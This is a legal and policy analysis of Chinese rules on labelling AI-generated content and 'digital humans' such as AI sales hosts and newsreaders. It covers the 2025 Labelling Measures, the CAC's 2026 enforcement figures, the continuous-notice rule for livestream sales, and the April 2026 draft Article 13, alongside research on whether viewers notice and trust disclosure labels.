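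Article 10 also prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or from supplying tools or services for doing so. This would cover an app sold to erase AI labels. A further clause forbids harming others through improper labelling, and could apply to someone who marked a genuine video of a rival as AI-generated to discredit it.

The word "maliciously" makes this ban narrower than Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which does not mention motive. An editor who trims the opening seconds of a video to save time may remove its only visible label without malice, but could still breach Article 18, because the Provisions remain in force and outrank the Measures. Article 13 of the Measures leaves their enforcement to other laws and rules.

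### A 60-second video with an AI presenter

Suppose a company generates a one-minute vertical video of an AI presenter, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 pixels tall. Since 5% of the shortest side is 54 pixels, the company can comply with the standard by showing "AI生成" in text 54 pixels tall in a corner of the video for the first two seconds.

On a phone screen 7 centimetres wide, the text would be about 3.5 millimetres tall. If the two Latin letters together are about as wide as one Chinese character, the label is roughly 162 pixels wide and covers 0.4% of the picture. The text is easier to read than the 20-pixel text that the 2023 guide allowed. But the label is visible for only 3.3% of the running time, and for one second if the viewer plays the video at double speed.

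A viewer who joins at the 30-second mark sees no label in the picture, because the label disappeared at the two-second mark. This viewer has to rely on the notice around the player to learn that the presenter is artificial. If the metadata is intact, the platform must add a prominent notice, but how long it has to stay there is less certain. The standard requires continuous display on interactive screens, and a regulator could argue that a video app's page is such a screen. However, in its answers, the CAC describes the standard's methods for explicit labels as instructions for companies that generate content, which suggests that platforms have more freedom.

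Outside the platform, the viewer has less protection. A friend who receives a downloaded copy gets the two-second label but no notice around the picture. If someone records the second half of the video from a screen and sends it on, the new clip has no visible label or metadata, so the recipient has only the presenter's appearance to go by.

The company may leave the label on for the full minute, much as the draft guide of August 2023 proposed. In short videos, a viewer who stays will probably have a chance to see even a two-second label, because these videos usually start from the beginning when someone scrolls to them and often repeat.

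Livestreams are different because they don't repeat. If the minimum for video applied to a three-hour sales broadcast, the label could be on screen for less than 0.02% of it. The requirement for a prominent notice around the player or the catch-all in Article 4 might address this, but neither sets a definite duration for a host's operator to meet.

The CAC recognised that digital humans needed more specific guidance. Yu's article of 2 February 2026 named "digital virtual humans" and AI agents as new applications for which practical labelling guidelines were still to come.

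## Labels in practice and the rule for AI sales presenters, September 2025 to March 2026

On 12 February 2026, more than five months after the Labelling Measures took effect, the CAC announced penalties for missing AI labels. It reported action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory.

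*人工智能月刊* (2026), the February bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree, lists the cases that the CAC publicised. Some accounts had posted invented animal stories, such as a dog rescuing a baby at a high-speed railway station and another dog taking a bomb apart. Others used swapped faces and cloned voices to pose as athletes, actors, presenters and business leaders, or sold AI-made New Year greetings from celebrities who had not authorised them. Accounts also depicted fires that never happened and put children's cartoon characters into gory scenes.

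All of these accounts seem to have done more than leave a label off harmless content. The CAC could have acted against a faked fire or a counterfeit celebrity under other rules. The animal videos come closest to a pure labelling case, but the CAC also complained that those accounts used made-up stories to attract viewers. The published cases therefore give little idea of what happens to a merchant whose synthetic host describes the product accurately but has no label.

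The last group of cases concerned people who helped others remove labels. Accounts on Xiaohongshu shared tutorials and software, including a tool advertised for pictures from Doubao, the chatbot of Douyin's owner ByteDance. Shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Pinduoduo sold similar tutorials, programs and services until the platforms withdrew them. Article 10 of the Labelling Measures bans this trade. People bought from these shops even though users can lawfully ask a provider for a copy without a visible label, perhaps because doing so leaves a record of who received the copy.

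### Tools that did not label properly

Labels can also be missing because the generating tool never added them properly. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that regulators had punished three services for this failure. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists regulatory inquiries, orders to correct the problem, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible, but mentions no fines.

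Xinhua did not name the services. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) lists them as the video editor Jianying, a "Cat Box" app and an "Instant Dream AI" website. The text reads like a machine translation, and the last two are almost certainly Maoxiang, an app for chatting with AI characters, and Jimeng AI, which generates pictures and video. ByteDance owns all three.

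A fault in a popular tool matters more than one uploader's carelessness because it can leave every platform that receives the tool's videos without metadata to check. It is unclear which labels these services had left out, or how often.

### Making uploaders choose a label

In March 2026 regulators told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools, Yicai Global (2026) reported. Two months later, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026), they required platforms to make uploaders pick one label from a fixed list before publishing a short video. The list covers fiction as well as AI-generated material.

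The Labelling Measures had only required platforms to provide a labelling function and remind uploaders to use it. Requiring uploaders to choose a label should stop them from forgetting, but it does less to stop them from lying, since they can pick the wrong label as easily as they could previously skip the step.

Early results suggest that many labels were missing or wrong. CCTV News reported on 10 July 2026 that in nearly two months the main platforms had removed more than 241,000 short videos for breaking the labelling rules, penalised over 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels more than 1.275 million times. Regulators summoned some smaller platforms that had not applied the requirements strictly.

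But the cases published with these figures involve acting rather than AI. They include a man posing as a single father who delivers food with his child, and families staging quarrels between wives and mothers-in-law. The CAC gave no breakdown, so the 1.275 million corrections can't be read as a count of AI videos.

### What the enforcement figures measure

Most of the CAC's other 2026 totals have the same limitation. In the table, only the February figures relate specifically to unlabelled AI content.

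| Announced in 2026 | What the total covers | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | AI content without labels | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| 12 May | False, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos since January | Over 520,000 | Over 68,000 |
| 6 July | Misuse of AI, first phase of the campaign | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| 10 July | Short videos that broke labelling rules, including staged scenes | Over 241,000 | Over 21,000 |
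| 2 September | Misuse of AI, second phase of the campaign | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |
| 6 November | AI impersonation of public figures | Over 47,000 | 3,961 |

In May the CAC announced penalties for more than 98,000 accounts run by individuals and small publishers. The main complaint was that the accounts had published news without giving its source, though *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) also lists missing AI labels among the faults.

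The two largest totals come from a campaign against AI misuse that the CAC began in April. Its first phase dealt with poor labelling, unregistered AI models, weak content filters and the poisoning of training data. Xinhua reported in Chinese on 6 July 2026 that Huawei's app store had added a special check of AI apps' registration and labelling, and that the CAC's Jiangsu office had opened a channel for complaints about problems including missing labels. By then, the campaign had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, such as websites, apps and AI agents.

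The second phase turned to the content itself. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that Doubao and three rival chatbots, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot, had stepped up compliance with the labelling rules, though this is the regulator's own account. China.com.cn's report of the second phase (2026) includes cases of accounts that created AI digital humans to sell goods with false claims and misled older people. The CAC faulted these accounts for false promotion and did not say whether the digital humans were labelled.

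Sellers were still using fake versions of celebrities in the autumn. CCTV News reported on 6 November 2026 that accounts on WeChat, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had imitated famous people's faces and voices to promote products. Some used photographs of the celebrities' relatives instead.

These totals do not show whether labelling is improving. The 2025 AI campaign had removed about 960,000 items by June of that year, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026), so the first phase in 2026 removed more than six times as many. But the supply of AI content was growing faster. According to Xinhua, China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times the number a year earlier. The February removals amount to about one item for every 3,700 of those clips. This comparison is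 rough, because the two figures cover different periods and kinds of content, and nobody has published how many of the 2 billion clips lacked a label.

### Measuring how much content has labels

Estimating compliance requires collecting videos whether or not they have labels, deciding which were made with AI, and counting how many of those are labelled. The research group AI Forensics did this in June 2025 for Instagram and TikTok, the international counterpart of Douyin. Its study, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), found that about one in four TikTok videos in its search results contained AI content. Only around half of the TikTok content with synthetic imagery had an AI label.

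*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which examines labelling under European law, gives more detail on the same audit. The researchers searched common hashtags unrelated to AI and found that creators had applied most of the labels themselves. On Instagram, less than a quarter of the AI content was labelled, even counting AI hashtags in captions as labels.

These results can't be applied to Douyin, because TikTok serves other countries under other laws and the audit took place before China's Labelling Measures took effect. The count also depended on the researchers recognising AI content, so it may have missed convincing fakes. The audit is more useful as evidence about voluntary declarations. Over 80% of the synthetic content in the TikTok results came from accounts that specialise in automated AI content. An owner who publishes that much has little reason to declare each video unless the platform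 checks. China's system has the same weakness whenever a file arrives without metadata.

### The livestream rule of February 2026

AI sales presenters are already subject to a stricter rule than other AI video. The *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025), or Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Livestream E-commerce, took effect on 1 February 2026. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the CAC issued them by numbered order, so they are a departmental rule and rank above the Labelling Measures.

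Article 37 applies when someone sells goods or services in a livestream using images or video of people generated by "AI and other technologies". The figure must have the labels that national rules require. The livestream's operator must also "continuously alert consumers" (持续向消费者提示) that such technology generated the figure.

The notice therefore has to be continuous. In the earlier example of a three-hour sales broadcast, the operator could no longer argue that two seconds at the start were enough. Article 37 also has no confusion test for the continuous notice, although the labelling rules it refers to do contain one. A company with an obviously artificial host would therefore find it harder to claim an exemption under Article 37 than under the Labelling Measures.

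The duty falls on the "livestream room operator", the person or organisation that opens the sales room through a platform account or on its own website. Anyone who runs a room for somebody else has the same duties. A merchant who rents a virtual host from a software company must therefore make sure that viewers see the notice, and so must any agency that runs the merchant's broadcasts. Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the merchant was only a user and had no duty to add a missing label.

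Article 37 also makes the operator who manages or uses an AI-generated figure liable if the figure's use breaks the law, unless another law provides otherwise. The rules for human presenters could not cover such figures, because the Measures define livestream marketers as natural persons.

Several points remain open:

- Article 37 does not fix the notice's wording, size or position. Article 26 requires operators to "display" the seller's details continuously and "in a prominent manner", whereas Article 37 uses the looser verb "alert" and omits the word "prominent". An operator might argue that a spoken reminder every few minutes is enough, though text that stays on the screen is clearly safer.
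- The phrase "AI and other technologies" may cover a figure that artists model by hand and a performer moves. But the instruction to label the figure refers back to national rules that mostly concern AI, so a company could contest this reading.
- The Measures cover sales by audio livestream, yet Article 37 mentions only images and video. A cloned voice selling goods without a picture would need whatever label the Labelling Measures require, but apparently not the continuous notice.
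- Merchants often cut a livestream into short advertisements. Article 35 generally treats such clips as commercial advertising, and it is doubtful whether they still count as livestream selling. If they don't, the two-second minimum for ordinary video applies again.

### How regulators can enforce it

Unless a higher law sets another penalty, market regulators first order an operator who leaves out the notice to correct the mistake by a deadline. They can fine the operator 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses or if the case is serious. When the CAC handles a case, it first applies the Cybersecurity Law and related regulations. Where those don't apply, it can impose fines in the same range and also order a suspension of services. For sellers on a platform, offices in the county where the seller does business normally handle the case, so enforcement may be stricter in some places than in others.

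Platforms can act faster, and the Measures require them to monitor livestreams and respond promptly to violations, for example by warning the operator, reducing the stream's audience or suspending the stream. They must watch rooms with large followings or repeated violations more closely, including through real-time patrols. Article 17 also requires them to take effective measures against sellers who use AI to spread false commercial claims or impersonate others, and a platform that fails to do so faces the same range of fines. Article 37 does not require the platform to add the continuous notice itself.

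The rules on records make this duty easier to check than most labelling duties. Platforms must keep transaction information, including the replay of the livestream about the product, for at least three years after a sale. An investigator who receives a complaint a year later can watch the replay to see whether the notice disappeared.

### Whether viewers notice

Experiments on disclosure give some evidence of whether it matters how long a label is shown, although most of them concern advertisements, headlines or telephone calls rather than synthetic hosts. In the most direct comparison, *Sponsorship Disclosure* (Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens, 2012) divided 116 people into groups that saw a television programme with sponsored content and either no disclosure, a three-second notice or a six-second one. The six-second notice was better at helping viewers recognise the content as advertising.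 Those who recognised it became more critical of the content and, in turn, less favourable to the brand.

The study is small and old, and "sponsored" is a different message from "AI-generated". Still, even the shorter notice in the experiment stayed on screen longer than China's two-second minimum for a label on a video. A viewer looking at the presenter's face or the product may miss text that disappears so soon. The experiment did not test a notice that stays for an hour. Viewers might stop paying attention to one, but it would still be there when they began to wonder about the host.

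### Whether labels change trust and purchases

Labels seem to reduce trust, including trust in accurate material. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Many participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without human help.

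A seller might therefore lose some trust by disclosing that the host is synthetic. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues found a much larger effect on purchases. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

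That number is a poor forecast for a shopping stream in 2026. The calls followed a rigid script, the customers could not see anyone, and people have since become far more used to talking to software. In the experiment, disclosure hurt sales less among customers who had experience with AI, and less when it came later in the call. Sellers therefore have a motive to delay the notice or keep it brief, but Article 37 requires it throughout the sale.

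People can be influenced by a video even when they know it is artificial. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to an offence. Many who had been warned beforehand still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. Similarly, a shopper could read "AI-generated" under a synthetic doctor and still believe that the pills work. Displaying the label for longer might remind the shopper that the doctor is synthetic, but it would not correct the claim about the pills.

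### What happens to content without a label

Labelling some content can make the rest look more credible. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), a study of warnings on false news, includes an experiment with 1,568 participants. People who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of the false headlines were willing to share 16.1% of those with warnings and 36.2% of those without. They had apparently taken the absence of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the story.

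The effect on livestreams could be weaker, because an AI label doesn't indicate whether content is true. Still, a shopper who sees a permanent notice on every honest synthetic host will learn to treat a host without one as human. That is useful if nearly all operators comply, but it also gives swindlers more to gain by leaving the notice off. A two-second notice creates less of this false confidence, because viewers who see no label can't tell whether they missed it.

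Pennycook and colleagues found that marking some true headlines as verified eliminated the effect. The equivalent for livestreams would be a mark showing that the platform had confirmed the presenter was human. Platforms already have much of the information they would need, because the livestream measures require them to check the real identities of human presenters, though not to show viewers the result.

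## The April 2026 draft: what the "digital human" label requires

Article 37 of the livestream measures applies only when a digital figure is selling something. The CAC's draft, published on 3 April 2026, would also require a continuous notice on digital newsreaders, tutors and entertainers, and would prescribe the notice's key words. The draft has 27 articles in five chapters, according to *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (China National Radio, 2026). Article 13 contains the label requirement. It is in the chapter on service standards, which follows a chapter on consent and the protection of minors.

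### The wording of Article 13

According to 黄, Article 13 applies from the start of a digital human service. The service provider, the service user and any service that distributes online content must continuously display a prominent notice containing the words "digital human" (数字人) in the area where the figure appears. They must also comply with the national rules on labelling AI-generated content. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* lists the same requirements in English.

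An operator would have to show the notice from the start of the service, without waiting for a viewer to ask whether the host is real. A livestream presumably starts when the figure goes on air, while a customer-service session more likely starts when each customer opens the window. The difference hardly matters if the notice stays up whenever the figure is on screen.

**Who has to label.** In Ma's translation, the draft defines a service provider as an organisation or individual that provides digital human services, and a service user as one that uses them to produce, reproduce or publish information. 黄 says a brand that rents a virtual host is usually a user, and that its dealers, marketing firms and influencer agencies may be too. Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, none of these businesses had to add a label if one was missing.

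Article 13 does not list technical supporters, so a company that supplies only the motion-capture software or the speech engine would have no duty to display the notice. The article also does not rank the three groups that do have this duty, or specify whether a label added by one of them is enough for the others. One label is presumably enough, since repeating it would give viewers no new information.

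Article 13 requires the label to appear in the "display area" (展示区域), which could mean the picture itself or the part of the page that contains the player. The difference matters for downloads, because a downloaded video keeps only the words in the picture. The label's position also matters when a human and a digital human present a programme together. A notice in the corner of the screen would be in the display area on most readings, but viewers might not know which presenter it describes. Placing the label next to the digital human would solve this, though Article 13 doesn't clearly require it.

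The label must be shown 全程持续, a phrase that combines "for the whole course" with "continuously", so a notice that fades after the start or appears only every few minutes would not comply. However, the article sets no text size, so the word "prominent" is the only protection against tiny grey letters.

The notice must contain the characters 数字人 ("digital human"), but it can include other words. The Chinese for "A digital human is presenting this programme" would pass, while "virtual presenter" (虚拟主播) would not. Read literally, the requirement would also rule out the draft's own full term, 数字虚拟人, because the word for "virtual" (虚拟) splits the three characters. A fine for using the full term seems unlikely, but a careful company would use the short form.

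Article 13 applies in addition to the Labelling Measures. GB 45438-2025 requires the wording of AI content labels to include "AI" or 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), together with "generated" or "synthesised". 数字人 ("digital human") alone would therefore not meet the standard, nor would "AI数字人" ("AI digital human"), which lacks a word for "generated" or "synthesised". "AI生成" ("AI-generated") alone would not satisfy Article 13. A combined notice such as "AI生成数字人" ("AI-generated digital human") seems to satisfy both rules.

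The reference to the AI rules is harder to interpret for a figure made without AI. It could mean that the operator must follow those rules wherever they apply, in which case they would not apply to this figure. It could also mean that every "digital human" notice must follow the form that those rules prescribe. The first reading is much more sensible, because the second would require an animator to falsely label a hand-drawn figure as AI-generated.

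### Which displays need it

Accounts disagree about how much the label covers. Reuters reported that it would go on all virtual human content. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes a duty on providers of "interactive digital human services (including voice chat)". A law firm's summary on the legal commentary site Mondaq says that the draft requires disclosure of "any use of a digital human".

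Tang's version seems too narrow. Neither 黄 nor Digital Policy Alert mentions interaction as a condition of Article 13, and 黄 lists non-interactive figures, which companies use for one-way display, as a type of digital human.

The difference may come from the definition. Tang joins the figure's traits with "and", so a digital human would need a voice, behaviour, an ability to interact and a personality. The Chinese wording that 陈 and China National Radio reproduce uses 或者 ("or"), so a recorded newsreader who cannot answer questions is a digital human under that wording but not under Tang's.

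Reuters and the law firm are closer, but "all" and "any" are too broad. According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft applies only to internet information services provided to the public in China through digital humans. A safety video that a factory shows only to its own staff would seem to fall outside that scope, as would a digital guide on a museum screen with no internet connection. The same guide in the museum's app would need the label.

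The law firm's Mondaq summary is also more cautious than necessary about duration. It says disclosure "will likely apply throughout the use", but the draft explicitly requires this with the words 全程持续 ("continuously throughout").

### A label for figures, whether or not AI made them

As Ma notes, the definition covers figures driven by motion capture as well as those controlled by software. It also includes ordinary computer graphics, so the label would apply to more than AI content.

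Suppose an artist models a digital character by hand, and an actor controls its movements with a motion-capture suit and speaks for it in their own voice. The Deep Synthesis Provisions may not apply to the character, and the Labelling Measures probably don't. Article 13 would apply to it just as it would to a character generated by a neural network.

Most AI content would not need the "digital human" label because it has no human figure in it. Examples include a generated landscape and a cloned voice over real footage of a factory.

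Viewers can therefore learn from the label that the human-looking figure is artificial, but not whether AI made it or whether a person is speaking through it. The label can stay the same when software takes over a customer-service figure from an employee, although the 2023 guide recommended a separate notice at that point. A customer about to describe a medical problem might care more about that handover than about whether the figure is artificial.

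For a live performer, an operator could use the more accurate label "数字人（真人驱动）", or "digital human (driven by a real person)", which contains the required words. Article 13 would allow this addition but not require it.

### How the draft compares with the earlier rules

The table sets the draft beside the two general labelling regimes. The livestream measures, which apply only to sales, are not included.

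| | Deep Synthesis Provisions, from 2023 | Labelling Measures and standard, from 2025 | Draft Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a visible label | A listed service that may confuse the public | The same test for the company that generates the content; for platforms, metadata, a declaration or detected traces of AI | The display of a digital human in an online service to the public |
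| Technology covered | Generative and synthesis algorithms | AI | Computer graphics, digital image processing or AI |
| Who must label | Service provider | Service provider, distribution platform and the person who publishes the content | Service provider, service user and distribution platform |
| Wording | Not fixed | "AI" or 人工智能, with 生成 or 合成 | Must contain 数字人 |
| Duration | Not fixed | Two seconds at the start of a video; continuous on interactive screens | Continuous for the whole display |
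| Hidden marks | A mark on all output, which may be hidden or visible | Metadata required, watermarks encouraged | None in Article 13 itself; the existing AI rules still apply |

The biggest change, shown in the first row, is that Article 13 has no confusion test, so a company's opinion about whether its figure could cause confusion would no longer matter. A photorealistic host and an obviously artificial one would need the same label wording for the same length of time if both simulate human appearance.

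The hand-modelled, person-driven figure in the last row would need a visible notice but might have no metadata, because the metadata rules concern AI content. If someone cropped out the notice and uploaded the video elsewhere, the next platform would have no technical mark to read. An AI-generated figure's metadata might survive the crop.

### An AI newsreader

The draft most clearly covers a photorealistic newsreader that software generates and controls, because it looks human, has a voice and appears in a service to the public. The words 数字人 ("digital human") would have to stay on the screen throughout the bulletin. Because AI made the figure, the file would also need metadata and the usual AI label.

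If the broadcaster rents the newsreader from a software company and posts the bulletin on Douyin, the software company is the provider, the broadcaster is the user and Douyin is the distribution platform. All three would have to display the notice. A viewer who joined halfway through would see it, whereas they would miss the minimum label required for ordinary video. A friend who received a clip of the second half would also see the notice, as long as the words were part of the picture.

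The labelling duty is slightly unclear when the bulletin cuts to footage of a flood while the newsreader keeps talking. The figure has left the screen, so there is arguably no display area to label. But Digital Policy Alert describes the duty as lasting "throughout the entire service process", and the service has not stopped. Leaving the label up is safer, but viewers might think the flood footage is artificial. Wording such as "the newsreader is a digital human" would prevent that.

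### A cartoon streamer with a performer behind it

A streamer might appear as an anime-style girl with large eyes and blue hair, controlling the figure through a camera at home and speaking in her own voice. The technology and the method of control both fit the definition, but it is unclear whether a drawing like this "simulates human appearance".

The definition probably covers the figure, since it has a human face and body, the definition doesn't require realism, and 黄 includes cartoon figures. 陈 says the whole field grew out of simulating anime-style characters for entertainment. Ordinary usage also supports this reading. *上海完成完全虚拟人音频数据产品知识产权登记* (2026), a Xinhua report on the registration of the singer Luo Tianyi's voice data in Shanghai, calls her a "fully virtual human". That is weak evidence about a legal term, but it would be strange if the definition excluded the best-known virtual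 human in China.

The best argument for excluding cartoon figures comes from Sun Mingxi of the Beijing Internet Court. Sun told 王 that the core of the draft is controlling "high realism" risks, and that it is aimed at confusion over figures and at disorderly content. Viewers don't mistake a blue-haired drawing for a filmed woman, so a court or regulator guided by Sun's remark could read "simulating human appearance" as "passing for human". But the drafters did not write a threshold of realism into the definition, and the officials 王 quotes don't discuss cartoons.

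The streamer would therefore probably need the label, even if she worked without a studio, because service users include individuals. A talking cat is more likely to be exempt, but it is unclear whether one that walks upright, wears a suit and has human hands would be.

The label could even mislead the anime streamer's audience. Many viewers associate "digital human" with AI, so some might think software is answering them when a person is. The longer wording that mentions a live performer would be more useful here than the minimum wording.

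### A voice without a face

A telephone agent or smart speaker has a voice and behaviour, can interact, and may have a personality, but it does not simulate human appearance. It is therefore not a digital human, and Article 13 would not apply to it. Tang's phrase "including voice chat" makes sense only if it refers to a visible figure that also talks.

The voice still has to comply with the older rules on automated conversation and synthetic speech.

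A voice may not deserve the lighter treatment. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Han Kun, argues that a text or voice service with no body can attract more emotional attachment than one with a face, because users can imagine whoever they like. It says that emotional manipulation and dependence remain concentrated in such services. It defends separate rules on the ground that a visible figure brings different risks, which are confusion about identity and the misuse of someone's likeness. The Companion Measures cover emotional interaction in any form of service.

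Voice agents are harder to classify when a company adds a picture. An agent shown as a moving waveform has no human appearance, but one shown as a portrait of a woman whose lips move is a digital human. The status of a still portrait is less clear. It looks human and comes with a voice, and 黄's classification includes two-dimensional figures, but one could argue that the picture is only an icon for the voice. To avoid the label, a company could replace the portrait with a coloured circle and keep everything else.

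### A digital character in a film clip

Article 13 is hardest to apply to films. For example, a studio might build a computer-generated double of a living actor, with the actor's permission, for a scene in which the character falls from a roof. A streaming site might then show the film, and a fan might post the scene on Douyin.

The stunt double matches the definition of a digital human, but it is less certain whether the film is a service provided "through" one. On a narrow reading, the digital human has to deliver the service, as a host, guide or shop assistant does. A stunt double is only part of a story, so neither the studio nor the streaming site would need to label it. On a wide reading, any online content that displays a digital human counts as such a service.

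Some evidence supports the wide reading. CGTN lists entertainment among the fields the draft covers and film authorities among the departments that would help enforce it. Legal Daily describes AI actors in drama series as digital virtual humans. In Ma's translation, "service user" includes people who use a digital human service to produce information, which could describe a film-maker who rents an AI actor.

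None of this is decisive. Film authorities could be on the list because studios make digital idols and license actors' likenesses, and regulators don't have to use a term the way a newspaper does. Still, a producer with an AI actor in the lead role would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading. Makers of AI micro-dramas already have to put a notice in every episode, and Article 13 would require a permanent notice instead of an occasional one.

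The wide reading produces strange results for ordinary special effects. If a crowd scene contained hundreds of digital extras with human appearance and behaviour, the words "digital human" would be on screen whenever one of them was visible, even if the leading actors were real. The same scene would have no label in a cinema, because a cinema is not an internet information service. Under the Labelling Measures, a film-maker can ask the provider for a copy without the visible AI label, but Article 13, as 黄 sets it out, contains no equivalent exception.

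Neither the definition nor Article 13 distinguishes between a digital human that addresses the audience as itself, for example to give news or recommend a product, and a character in recognisable fiction. A sensible rule would require the label for the former and exempt the latter. Under that rule, a fan's clip would need no label while it remained recognisable as a film scene, but the exemption would end if someone cut out the double's face and made it recommend pills.

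### The officials' case for the label

The main argument for the continuous notice, 王 reports, is that it would protect viewers' right to be informed and their ability to tell what they are looking at. Du Cuilan of the national internet emergency response centre adds that service users, such as merchants, would have the same duty as providers to disclose a figure's identity. A merchant could no longer answer a complaint by blaming the company that made the digital host.

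Yu Xun, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, told China National Radio why this duty could not rest on companies alone. Responsibility for complex technology used to fall on a few large platforms and providers, Yu said, but cheap AI tools now let ordinary users create and publish digital humans. Yu sees the draft as making users share responsibility for technology they used to only consume.

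The lawyers 段 and colleagues give a more specific reason for singling out figures with faces. They argue that a lifelike face, voice and expressions give an algorithm an identity that people can recognise and trust. A user who starts out talking to a tool may come to feel they are talking to a particular person, such as a film star or a dead relative. In their view, the Companion Measures regulate how an algorithm behaves towards people, while the draft regulates whose identity it appears under.

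This explains the draft's consent rules better than it explains the label. Viewers who see the words "digital human" under a fake film star learn that no camera filmed a person, but not whose face they are seeing or whether the star agreed. Knowing that no person was filmed is important when the figure is a newsreader or a doctor, since viewers may rely on the training and experience they think the person has.

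Advertising gives the clearest example. 万's *数字人无法“亲测”，“AI生成”更不可免责* (2026) comments on a report by the state broadcaster CCTV about digital humans that claim to have tried the products they sell. One said it had worn a pair of cosmetic contact lenses for a day and found them very comfortable. Others posed as medical staff and promised that a supplement would dissolve "rubbish" in the blood vessels. Tools that cost a few dozen yuan can produce batches of such videos in minutes.

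A continuous "digital human" notice would work quite well against the claim about the lenses, since a shopper who reads it can work out that the speaker has no eyes. An "AI-generated" label would help less, because it could refer to the background or the editing. Neither label would refute the claim about blood vessels.

万 writes that the people who write the script, promote the product, place the advertisement and make the sale all remain liable even when the content is labelled "AI-generated", although many merchants treat the label as a way to escape liability. On the Mondaq summary's similar reading of the draft, the law would probably treat false advertising by a virtual human like any other false advertising.

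### The case that the scope is too wide or unclear

Ma criticises the draft's "one-size-fits-all" approach to duties in general, including human review and risk monitoring, but part of the criticism applies to the label. Ma suggests that large-scale commercial providers might reasonably face stricter requirements than individuals with personal creative projects. Under Article 13, the anime streamer at home, who is one such individual, would face the same requirements as a national broadcaster.

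陈 would grade the rules by risk instead of by the operator's size. Medical diagnosis and financial transactions would need licences and full audits. Entertainment and basic customer service would get advice on compliance and lighter supervision, mostly during or after the service. 陈 still wants the draft in force soon and doesn't propose dropping the label for entertainers.

That combination is defensible because displaying a three-character label in the corner of a stream costs an individual almost nothing, whereas hiring a team of human reviewers could put her out of business. A uniform label is also easier for viewers to learn. If small creators were exempt, viewers could not tell whether a host without a label was a real person or a digital human with few followers.

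The objection about realism is harder to answer. If the label is meant to prevent confusion, as Sun's remarks suggest, it serves no purpose on a figure that confuses nobody. But bringing back the confusion test would again let companies decide, and they have a motive to judge their own figures unconvincing. The CAC could instead keep the strict rule for anything close to photorealistic and publish examples of drawn figures that don't need the label.

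Read literally, the definition seems to cover the computer-controlled villagers and soldiers in many online games, who look human, speak and respond to the player. These games also reach the public over the internet. 黄 lists games among the sectors whose own rules Article 3 would preserve, but those rules would apply in addition to the draft. Players would learn nothing new from a permanent notice that a villager in a fantasy game is a digital human.

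The definition does not specify how much a real person's image must be altered before it becomes a "virtual figure". CGTN illustrates the draft with the 2021 videos in which an impersonator, Miles Fisher, appeared with Tom Cruise's face. It seems right to count the result as a person-driven digital human, because viewers saw a figure that did not exist. A livestreamer who uses a strong beauty filter also changes her face with digital image processing and drives the result herself, but most people would say that she is still the person on the screen.

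Huang Yongfeng, a researcher at Zhongguancun Laboratory, told Tang that the draft sets clear compliance boundaries for the industry, and Li Qiangzhi told 王 that it would help remove companies' compliance worries. They are right about synthetic newsreaders and sales hosts, whose operators would know that the label is compulsory, which words it must contain and how long it must be shown. A film studio, a game developer or the owner of a cartoon mascot would get less guidance from the draft. Ma recommends detailed rules or guidance with concrete examples and criteria, which would help these businesses more than another general definition.

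## What platforms, providers and users would have to do

Article 13 of the Draft Measures would make the service provider, the service user and the distribution platform responsible for the same label. Other articles add requirements for contracts, monitoring, records and complaint channels, which would help keep the label on the screen. Some of these requirements would also apply to the technical supporter.

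| Party | Typical example | Must it show the label? | Duties that support the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical supporter | Maker of a speech engine | No | Agreement with the provider; algorithm filing in some cases (Article 21) |
| Service provider | Company that rents out avatars | Yes | Monitoring, human review, logs, agreements, complaints and action against violators (Articles 15, 16 and 20); algorithm filing in some cases (Article 21) |
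| Service user | Brand, agency or individual streamer | Yes | Monitoring, human review and logs (Article 15) |
| Distribution platform | Douyin or JD.com | Yes | Reviewing content and blocking violations |

The article numbers come from the lawyers 黄 and Ma. Ma discusses Articles 15, 16 and 20 together, so the table groups them too.

### Contracts and the line between provider and user

A provider would have to sign agreements with its technical supporters and users. According to Ma, the agreements must set out each side's rights and duties on content security and on collecting, using and storing data. 黄 recommends that retailers also agree who adds the AI label and who adds the "digital human" notice. 黄's model contract also covers complaints, emergency removal, help with logs and compensation.

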